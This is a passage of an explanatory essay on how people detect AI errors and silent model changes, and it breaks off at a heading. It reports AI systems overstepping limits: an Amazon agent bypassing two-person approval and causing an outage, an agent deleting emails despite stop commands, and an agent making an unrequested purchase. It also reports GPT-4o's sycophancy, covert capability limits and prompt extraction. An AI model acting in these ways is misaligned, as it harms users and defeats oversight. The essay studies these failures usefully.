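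The customer is best placed to correct the summary because she knows what she paid, but she does not normally see it. Pilots guard against a similar risk by reading instructions back, and a support worker could do the same by asking, "You paid 653 and got back 598, is that right?" The Taobao worker did something similar, perhaps by accident, by asking about the order number, which prompted the customer to repeat the price. Confirming one sentence is also much less work for a customer than explaining everything again.

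In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a "tested handover" as one pattern for designing AI systems. They argue that neither a correct output nor an explanation the reader finds clear proves that the reader has understood. Their paper is conceptual and uses two invented cases, about an energy technology and public investment, so it offers no evidence on support desks. Researchers still need to measure how often AI-written summaries mislead the workers who receive them, and how many of those mistakes a read-back would catch.

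A read-back would add one exchange to a chat, and the average Taobao chat has about seven. Customers who are already angry may resent the extra exchange. But the Taobao workers asked the fewest useful questions in chats with angry customers, and those customers most often had to come back.

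## Who notices when an AI system is changed or works unwatched?

Unlike the customers who took Cursor's "Sam" for a person, people who open ChatGPT know that it is a program, but they may not know when that program has changed. A company running an AI service can replace the model behind a name, rewrite its hidden instructions or pass a request to another model without changing how the chat window looks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) cites earlier researchers who gave ChatGPT's underlying model the same kinds of task in March 2023 and again that June, and got different results.

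Work can also go unseen when a user gives an AI agent a job and looks only at the result. She knows she has handed the job over, but she doesn't see the steps in between.

### An update that users liked too much

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. But the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

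Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's tests with fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was badly suited to finding this fault, because people who enjoy flattery give it good ratings. Users' approval probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and believes they probably made it more agreeable.

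Users' complaints were more useful than their ratings. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

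Three days is quick, probably because the fault was widespread and easy to recognise. Anyone can see that a terrible business plan doesn't deserve lavish praise.

Outsiders had more trouble finding the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the update's hidden instructions and compared them with those in use after the rollback. He thought the differences could explain the flattery. But OpenAI blamed the training and had changed the instructions as a first remedy, so the differences he found may have been part of the fix.

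### A month of faulty replies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took longer to find a less obvious problem that summer. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault from 5 August to 4 September. The fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when the effect grew. A second fault ran from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began.

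The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, and that the problems at first looked like normal variation.

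A small fault can look like normal variation. Suppose a service has a million users, and 2,000 of them complain in an ordinary week that its answers have got worse. A fault then affects 1% of users and makes them five times as likely to complain. Those 10,000 people send 100 complaints instead of 20, so the total rises to 2,080. The weekly total would often vary by 45 or more through chance alone. If the same fault affected 16% of users, the total would rise to 3,280, which is hard to miss.

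The routing also made users' experiences harder to compare. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial copy of Anthropic's report, describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. If each request had a separate 16% chance of going wrong, 83% of people who sent ten requests would see at least one bad reply. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% would see ten bad replies and everyone else would see none. The affected users would have stronger evidence of a problem, but most people they asked would report no trouble.

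Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. In a passage that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company also denied cutting quality to cope with demand. The denial suggests that some people had suspected this, and users who correctly notice that a service has got worse can still mistake the cause.

### Staff who were using a different version

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

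| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude reasoned for less time by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Hidden instructions told Claude to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead it cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working but increasingly without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and used its tools oddly.

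The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and staff who used the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version its customers have, which would give them a chance to notice the same faults.

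The instruction to write less had passed weeks of testing. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed that this instruction had reduced performance by 3%. A single user would probably struggle to notice a drop that small, so in this case formal monitoring, once complaints had prompted it, worked better than relying on users to identify the problem.

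Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted specific examples it could reproduce. InfoQ (2026) reports that one outside user audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Few customers would do this, but saved sessions let users compare without relying on memory.

The first change lasted longest even though Anthropic had announced it in the product. Anthropic had made it deliberately, so there was no bug to find, and people disagreed about whether faster answers were worth the loss. After complaints began, the company added notices showing users how to restore the old setting, but most kept the new one. Some may have preferred it, and others may have ignored the notices.

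### How reliable are complaints?

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber* points out that people have complained of decline in almost every widely used language model. Such complaints can arise even when a model hasn't changed, because users get used to good answers and expect more. A provider that investigated every complaint would therefore waste much of its time. To separate rising standards from real decline, the study uses Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies without knowing which model wrote them, and follows the same raters over time while the system stays fixed.

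The timing of complaints can also help show whether a system has changed. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using. Some versions drew stronger criticism than others, and users often complained by comparing the new version with an older one. Gradually rising standards would not easily explain a jump in criticism at one release. But many of the complaints were about advertisements, login problems and content filters, so a rise in negative reviews does not necessarily mean that the model had changed.

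### Claude Fable 5's open and hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against misuse. Requests about risky cybersecurity or biology went to a less capable model, and users saw a notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about developing advanced AI models, but the safeguards deliberately weakened those answers, with no notice to the user.

Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). AI researchers found out about the limits from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. The paragraph states that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).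 Within hours of the release, researchers and developers were protesting on social media. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible (Goldman, 2026; Willison, 2026).

The correction was fast, but it is poor evidence that users can detect weakened answers, because Anthropic had described the policy in the system card. Without that description, a researcher who got a disappointing answer to a hard problem could easily have concluded that the problem was too hard for the model. At 0.03%, a user with typical requests would encounter the safeguard three times in 10,000 requests. Specialists in AI development, who were best able to judge the answers, would have encountered it far more often.

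Anthropic hid the blocks to avoid showing the people most willing to break its rules which requests to reword. But hidden blocks also mislead legitimate users whose requests the software has misclassified, and those users cannot report a mistake they do not know about.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists some AI development work among the requests that trigger a visible switch to another model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. If the user turns switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who connect their own software to Claude must set up switching themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard success code along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the code could mistake the block for a completed answer.

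In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted some Codex users to an older model without telling them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a programmer describes using GPT-5.3-Codex on 12 February when it suddenly became slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logs and found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. Until then he had been in much the same position as a pilot with mode confusion. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, relays the company's explanation that it rerouted suspicious cybersecurity work and planned to add notices. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) says the notices had appeared by late April and describes dozens of reports from developers whose ordinary work had triggered the rerouting.

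The programmer caught the switch because he noticed a difference and could confirm it in a log. We can't tell from his post how many other rerouted users noticed nothing or blamed a busy server.

### Can anyone tell which model is answering?

A good test would be to change the model partway through users' work and ask whether they noticed. The nearest evidence is an informal website that showed people unlabelled pairs of replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, while many still favoured GPT-4o. But the website measured only preference, and someone who prefers one model's replies when comparing them side by side can still miss a switch between the models during ordinary work.

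Software can identify AI models quite well from their answers to enough questions. *Forty Questions* (2026) compares a model's one-word answers with profiles of 94 known models. In a test with disguised names, it identified all ten models, though with such a small sample the true rate could be as low as 69%. In a separate test, 14 models received extra instructions, such as to act as a friendly assistant called Ava. With 31 questions asked four times each, the method still identified them 91% to 94% of the time.

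A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could mix the two models at random, or recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response reveals such a mixture. Honest providers also use different settings, which make a model's replies more or less predictable. These settings shift the whole batch of replies, whereas a substitute produces individual replies that remain unusual for the advertised model. *API-TAIL*'s method looks for those replies, and its tests covered 143,955 responses. Rival methods that allowed for the same honest settings could not detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests, more than many people send in a month.

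### Agents that work between checks

When an agent takes many steps alone, the user may not see an error until other work depends on it. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, so a user who checks after every step faces a 1% chance of an error at each check. If she checks only after 100 steps, the chance that at least one has gone wrong is 63%, and on average about 50 steps will have followed each error.

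Wang, Zhu and colleagues (not the team that studied Taobao) studied such cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). They searched 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. After reading the linked reports, they removed 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 in which the agent caused no actual failure, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between the agent and people, leaving 695.

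The search missed an estimated 230 incidents, about a quarter of those eligible. The estimate comes from a random sample of 280 records that the search had not selected, in which the researchers found 23 that belonged in the study. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the missed incidents affect the counts more than the categories.

Two researchers drafted the categories from 200 incidents and revised them with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. To test the result, both coded the same 139 incidents separately. Their agreement on the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They also recorded autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead. There were 453 incidents with low autonomy and 242 with high. An incident could involve several failure modes:

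| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
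| Boundary violation | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
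| Accumulated behavioural drift | Its behaviour gradually departs from its role | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | It keeps using permission given for something else | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it too much | 49 | 5 |

When AI systems had little autonomy, an undetected error was usually in something a person could read. The consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm, who had no duty to check the report, spotted them after publication. The academic knew enough to be suspicious and could read the report because it was public.

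Publishing an AI system's output does not always help people notice that a machine wrote it. A bot built on the language model GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week, and readers voted for its comments as if a person had written them. An engineer, rather than the people who had been talking to the bot, eventually identified it.

When an AI system works with more autonomy, its errors may be in something that people use but never read. An agent made by Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Most of those users had no reason to look at the code, and few could have understood it.

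An agent can also bypass a check that a company has deliberately set up. At Amazon, two people normally had to approve certain changes to live systems. The company's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed this rule, and then took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In other cases, people noticed the problem but could not act in time. A researcher at Meta watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer. By then it had deleted more than 200.

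Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model. For example, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs when asked to find cheap ones. If it had only been able to report what it found, the same misunderstanding would have produced a list instead of a purchase. The argument is convincing for cases like this, but the incidents do not include the same model doing the same task under different settings. They also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy cases come from the later years, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between older and newer products.

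### Why incident records give no detection rate

The table contains 152 undetected failures, 22% of the incidents. Somebody eventually noticed all 152, or they would not be in the records. The records omit errors that nobody ever noticed and most of those that a user caught and quietly corrected, so these figures don't measure how often people notice agents' errors in time.

Comparing the two levels of autonomy is no safer. Undetected failures make up 25% of the low-autonomy incidents and 16% of the high-autonomy ones, which might suggest that people are better at noticing the errors of autonomous agents. Invented numbers show how the records could give that impression when the opposite is true:

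| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that people notice in time | 700 | 500 |
| Of these, reported publicly | 70 | 50 |
| Failures that people do not notice in time | 300 | 500 |
| Of these, discovered later and reported publicly | 24 | 10 |
| True share not noticed in time | 30% | 50% |
| Share in the public records | 26% | 17% |

The records are misleading here because people are less likely to find errors buried in an agent's work. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between their counts.

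Comparing the two collections can give a rough idea of how many public incidents are missing from both. One collection had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six were in both. The second collection therefore contained 30% of the first one's incidents. If its 16 incidents were also 30% of all such incidents, the total was about 53, compared with the 30 that the two collections held between them. This assumes that the collections were compiled independently and include the same kinds of incidents, which is doubtful. Even a perfect version of the method would leave out errors that nobody notices, because it counts only incidents that could have reached one of the collections.

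## Would people catch more errors if the handover were visible?

Experiments can test what incident records cannot, because a researcher can plant an error, change what people see and count who notices.

They can also separate four explanations for missed errors that real automation projects usually mix together. The error may leave no trace, there may be fewer people around to notice it, those who remain may have lost the skill to recognise it, or they may trust the machine too much. Researchers call this last problem automation bias, where people accept a machine's output, or assume all is well because it raised no alarm, without checking enough.

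### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a company restores the missing trace and changes nothing else, so the same people do the same jobs with the same training.

| Why people miss errors | What restoring the trace should do | A further test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trace | Catches return to their old level almost at once | Hide the trace again and catches fall |
| Fewer people | Those who remain catch what they can, but the total stays below its old level | Add people |
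| Lost skill | People see the sign but cannot tell that anything is wrong | Switch the machine off and they still miss errors |
| Misplaced trust | People do not look, or look and believe the machine | Switch the machine off and they catch errors again |

Restoring the trace does little about either lost skill or misplaced trust, so only the further test can tell those two apart.

The earlier example of three independent bystanders, who together catch 49% of visible faults, shows how much the predictions can differ. Suppose every fault leaves a trace until automation changes one thing, or everything:

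| What automation changes | Faults caught | Faults caught once all leave a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one fault in five leaves a trace | 10% | 49% |
| One bystander remains | 20% | 20% |
| Each bystander is half as likely to recognise a fault | 27% | 27% |
| Each bystander is half as likely to look | 27% | 27% |
| All four at once | 1% | 5% |

In the last row, people catch five times as many errors once the trace is restored. A manager comparing the figures before and after would call that a success, but people still catch only about a tenth as many errors as they once did.

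### A mode change that pilots can feel

The best tests of the first explanation come from cockpits, where pilots often miss automatic mode changes shown only as letters on a small display. In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter describes two experiments that added a more noticeable cue. In both, instructor pilots had to report when the autopilot changed mode without a command, while also flying a desktop simulator, managing its automation and watching for traffic.

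Nikolic and Sarter tried two cues that pilots could see in their peripheral vision: a more conspicuous version of the usual display and a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Sklar and Sarter instead used a small device that vibrated against the pilot's wrist.

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) gives results for the touch experiment, which had 21 flight instructors in three equal groups. Those with only the usual display noticed 83% of the changes. Those who felt a vibration, with or without the display, noticed nearly all of them. The vibration helped most when pilots were busiest, and for one event those who felt it responded in about two seconds instead of five. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm it was applied to.

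Both visual cues also improved detection, but pilots still missed many changes. A follow-up experiment suggested that this was partly because a light is harder to notice against moving objects of a similar colour, which are common on modern flight decks.

The cues could also indicate which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, using different colours of light or vibrations on the inside or outside of the wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes marked by light and seven of 168 marked by touch.

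These results support the first explanation fairly directly, because the groups had the same kind of pilot, workload and autopilot. But the usual display was already a trace, so the experiments show the benefit of a more noticeable one. The misdirected taxi message at the simulated O'Hare, which only the crews without voice accepted, is a better test of having no trace at all.

The pilots on Sarter's simulator knew they had to report mode changes, which probably made the usual display seem more effective than it is on an ordinary flight. They also only had to notice a change, not judge whether it was wrong. In the 747 experiment with false modes, pilots who looked at the display almost never recognised the error. A vibration might have made all the pilots look, but most would probably still have missed the error.

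It is also unclear how long such a cue keeps working. A pilot may respond differently to a vibration after 10,000 harmless ones than after 20. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 publications and found that most studies took place in simulators or laboratories. Only one was a long-term study of everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

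### Missing a gauge in plain view

Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which the trace was always visible. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched several gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to six. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

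Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. (The report's discussion implies 35%, which does not match its averages.) Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six events, or 3%. Reliance on the aid is the most plausible cause, because the gauges moved the same way for both groups, everyone worked alone, and an hour or so is too short to lose a skill. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown they were wrong.

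"Trust" may be a slightly misleading word here, because the students underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt they could leave the gauges and map to the aid tended to miss more events. They seem to have considered monitoring the aid's job, even though they knew it sometimes failed.

The experiment also complicates the case for visible handovers. These students knew exactly which task a machine had taken over, which gave them a reason to stop watching that someone unaware of the machine would not have had.

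On the 88 events the aid handled properly, students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than those who did not. On the events where it gave no instruction or a wrong one, they gave about six fewer. Removing the aid would therefore have restored their attention but made their overall performance worse.

### Does a second person help?

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would catch what the first missed. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed all the buttons. The other shared responsibility for monitoring the screen but also had a stack of multiplication problems to do, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

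Student crews, whether pairs or individuals, missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between the two groups. In a journal article on crew size, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make either kind of error.

If the two students had watched independently, they should have missed far fewer events than a student working alone. If one student misses 40% of unannounced events, two independent students would both miss only 16%. Out of six events, that is about one missed instead of 2.4. An experiment with 96 crews would probably have detected a gap that large. Perhaps each student relied on the other as well as on the aid, or doing multiplication kept the second student from looking. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. A companion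 study with professional pilots found similar errors in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

This is evidence against the idea that more people automatically catch more errors, but it does not show that removing people is harmless. Both students watched the same screen and had the same instructions. By contrast, the flight engineer who noticed the falling fuel level had his own panel, and a pharmacist who counts out 38½ tablets handles the drug itself. People like these see parts of the work that others don't, and no experiment here removed one of them and counted the errors that followed. The claim that automation does harm by removing bystanders therefore rests mainly on plausible cases rather than experiments.

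The crew experiment also tested some simple remedies. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, which made no difference. Telling students that they must verify its instructions did not help significantly either. Students who were taught about automation bias and its two typical errors followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this teaching did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. When the aid fails to announce an event, even a student who has learned to be suspicious has no instruction to question.

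Attitudes vary among professional pilots too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits feel accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, so a general tendency to be careful may explain both the sense of accountability and the checking. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they expected but that were not there. This suggests that asking crews after an incident what they saw is a poor way to find out whether a trace was missing.

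### Doctors who knew the advice came from AI

A trial conducted between June and August 2025 tested automation bias in people with much more training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered evaluating its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

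Physicians who received only sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained an error, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the drop on the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

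The physicians knew that a machine wrote the advice, but knowing this was not enough to protect them. The trial cannot show whether it helped at all, because no group received the same advice labelled as a colleague's. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much the sound advice helped.

Radiologists made a similar mistake with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

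| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

All three groups rated the same images on the same scale, so their drops in accuracy can be compared with each other, but not with the 14 points in the physician trial, which measure something else. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right. Skill therefore seems to protect people against misplaced trust, so losing skill could make that trust more dangerous. The errors were more frequent than is usual for a commercial system, and the researchers had tried to win the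 radiologists' confidence, so the percentages may not apply in a clinic.

Showing people the machine's reasons is an unreliable way to help them catch errors, because an explanation helps only those who can judge whether it is sound. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently.

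Physicians do not always copy a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs of a chatbot's assessments in physicians' notes. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. People also overrule AI systems at work, as Taobao's supervisors did when they stepped into chats before any program had flagged a problem. But the analysis of the clinic notes did not involve planted errors, so although it shows that these physicians kept their own way of working, it does not show that they would have caught a mistake.

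### Do experts lose the skill to check?

The evidence for lost skill comes mainly from one study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

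In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

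The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The doctors knew when they were working without AI, so if misplaced trust were the whole explanation, their performance should have recovered on those days. It did not, as we would expect if they had lost skill.

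However, the study compared two periods and did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI. The detection rate for examinations *with* AI in the later period also raises doubts, because it was only 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the same measure from 36.7% to 44.7%. An AI system that normally helps should have kept the Polish doctors above their old rate, unless their unaided performance had fallen very far or something else had changed.

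The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The adjustment accounted for age only by dividing patients into those under and over 60. But a larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remained after adjustment, and points out that the study did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

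Workload may have changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that this could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine other patients. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study, but the study did not measure it.

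The falls were also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months even when nothing has changed. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, about 0.06 in each period, so any loss seems to have involved less advanced growths.

Even if AI did cause the fall, "lost skill" may be the wrong name for it. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. To rule out ordinary drift over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument makes it hard to believe that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI left them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it, and cite an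 experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark on the screen might keep searching less widely when working without AI.

That would be a habit formed by relying on the machine, somewhere between misplaced trust and lost skill, and it would probably be easier to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with AI for one period and without it for another. Habit would be the better explanation if their detection rate recovered within days of losing the AI. If recovery took months of practice, they would have lost a skill, and telling them more clearly when the AI was off would not restore it.

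## How can a handover be marked, and what does marking cost?

A designer can mark a handover with a sound, a label, a spoken sentence or a pause until somebody approves the next step. Every mark takes attention from people who usually have other work to do. Since most handovers go well, most marks take that attention without helping anyone catch an error, which is the best argument for seamless handovers.

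### What marks cost

Interruptions can cause errors as well as reveal them. In *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues watched 98 nurses give more than 4,000 drugs at two Australian hospitals. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity, and about 13% more clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. Nurses may be interrupted more on difficult shifts, so the interruptions may not have caused all of the increase.

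Warnings also stop working when they appear too often, because people get into the habit of dismissing them after seeing so many that did not matter. This is called alert fatigue. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million drug alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, between 2015 and 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them, compared with about 73% in an American inpatient study that the paper cites.

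The Riyadh software produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug order. A doctor prescribing 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths and could then get several warnings about duplicate drugs.

Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. The share for all overrides is probably higher, because the sample contained similar numbers of most kinds of alert, whereas nearly 80% of all alerts were about duplicates, which doctors were usually right to override. Weighting each kind by how often doctors overrode it gives about 87%.

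When overriding an alert is usually right, the exceptions are harder to spot. Doctors overrode 11,122 alerts about drug allergies, and the pharmacists who checked 37 of them thought 14 should have been heeded. At that rate, about 4,200 of the allergy overrides were mistakes, or one in every thousand overrides of any kind. Doctors apparently still read some alerts, because they overrode only 21 of 1,116 about stop orders.

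A mark can also make people take over when they should not. Suppose a machine gets 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, a person who redoes a case gets it wrong 5% of the time, and a warning flags 8 of the machine's 10 errors. If the warning flags 100 cases in all, the person makes 5 errors in them where the machine would have made 8, and the total falls from 10 to 7. If it flags 300 cases, the person makes 15 errors and the total rises to 17. Labelling every case and inviting people to step in would be worse still if they did so.

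Marking a handover can also drive customers away. In the best-known experiment on disclosure, sales fell by almost 80% when people were told that the caller was a chatbot.

### Feedback that does not interrupt

Most of these costs come from marks that require a response. Norman wanted something closer to the remarks of a talkative colleague, and operating theatres already have a crude version in the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. It beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch drops as the oxygen level drops. Nobody has to look at it or silence it. An anaesthetist with her back to the screen can hear the level falling, and so can the surgeon, who has no duty to monitor it.

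Sound of this kind repairs the first two links in the chain of detection, because it leaves a trace and reaches people who are not looking. It also avoids the need to choose a threshold. On the fuel-leak aircraft, a tone could have risen with the amount of correction, whereas an alarm on the control wheel would have had to go off at a set angle, say 10 degrees. A low setting would have caused false alarms on gusty days, and a high one would have taken up time in which the crew could have found the leak.

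The best evidence comes from the experiments in which pilots felt mode changes on their wrists or saw them at the edge of their vision, but those cues were brief rather than continuous. People may stop noticing a continuous signal, as they did with the slowly turning control wheels. It probably works best for one or two quantities that matter all the time, because fifteen rising and falling tones in an operating theatre or cockpit would be unbearable.

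### Saying it aloud

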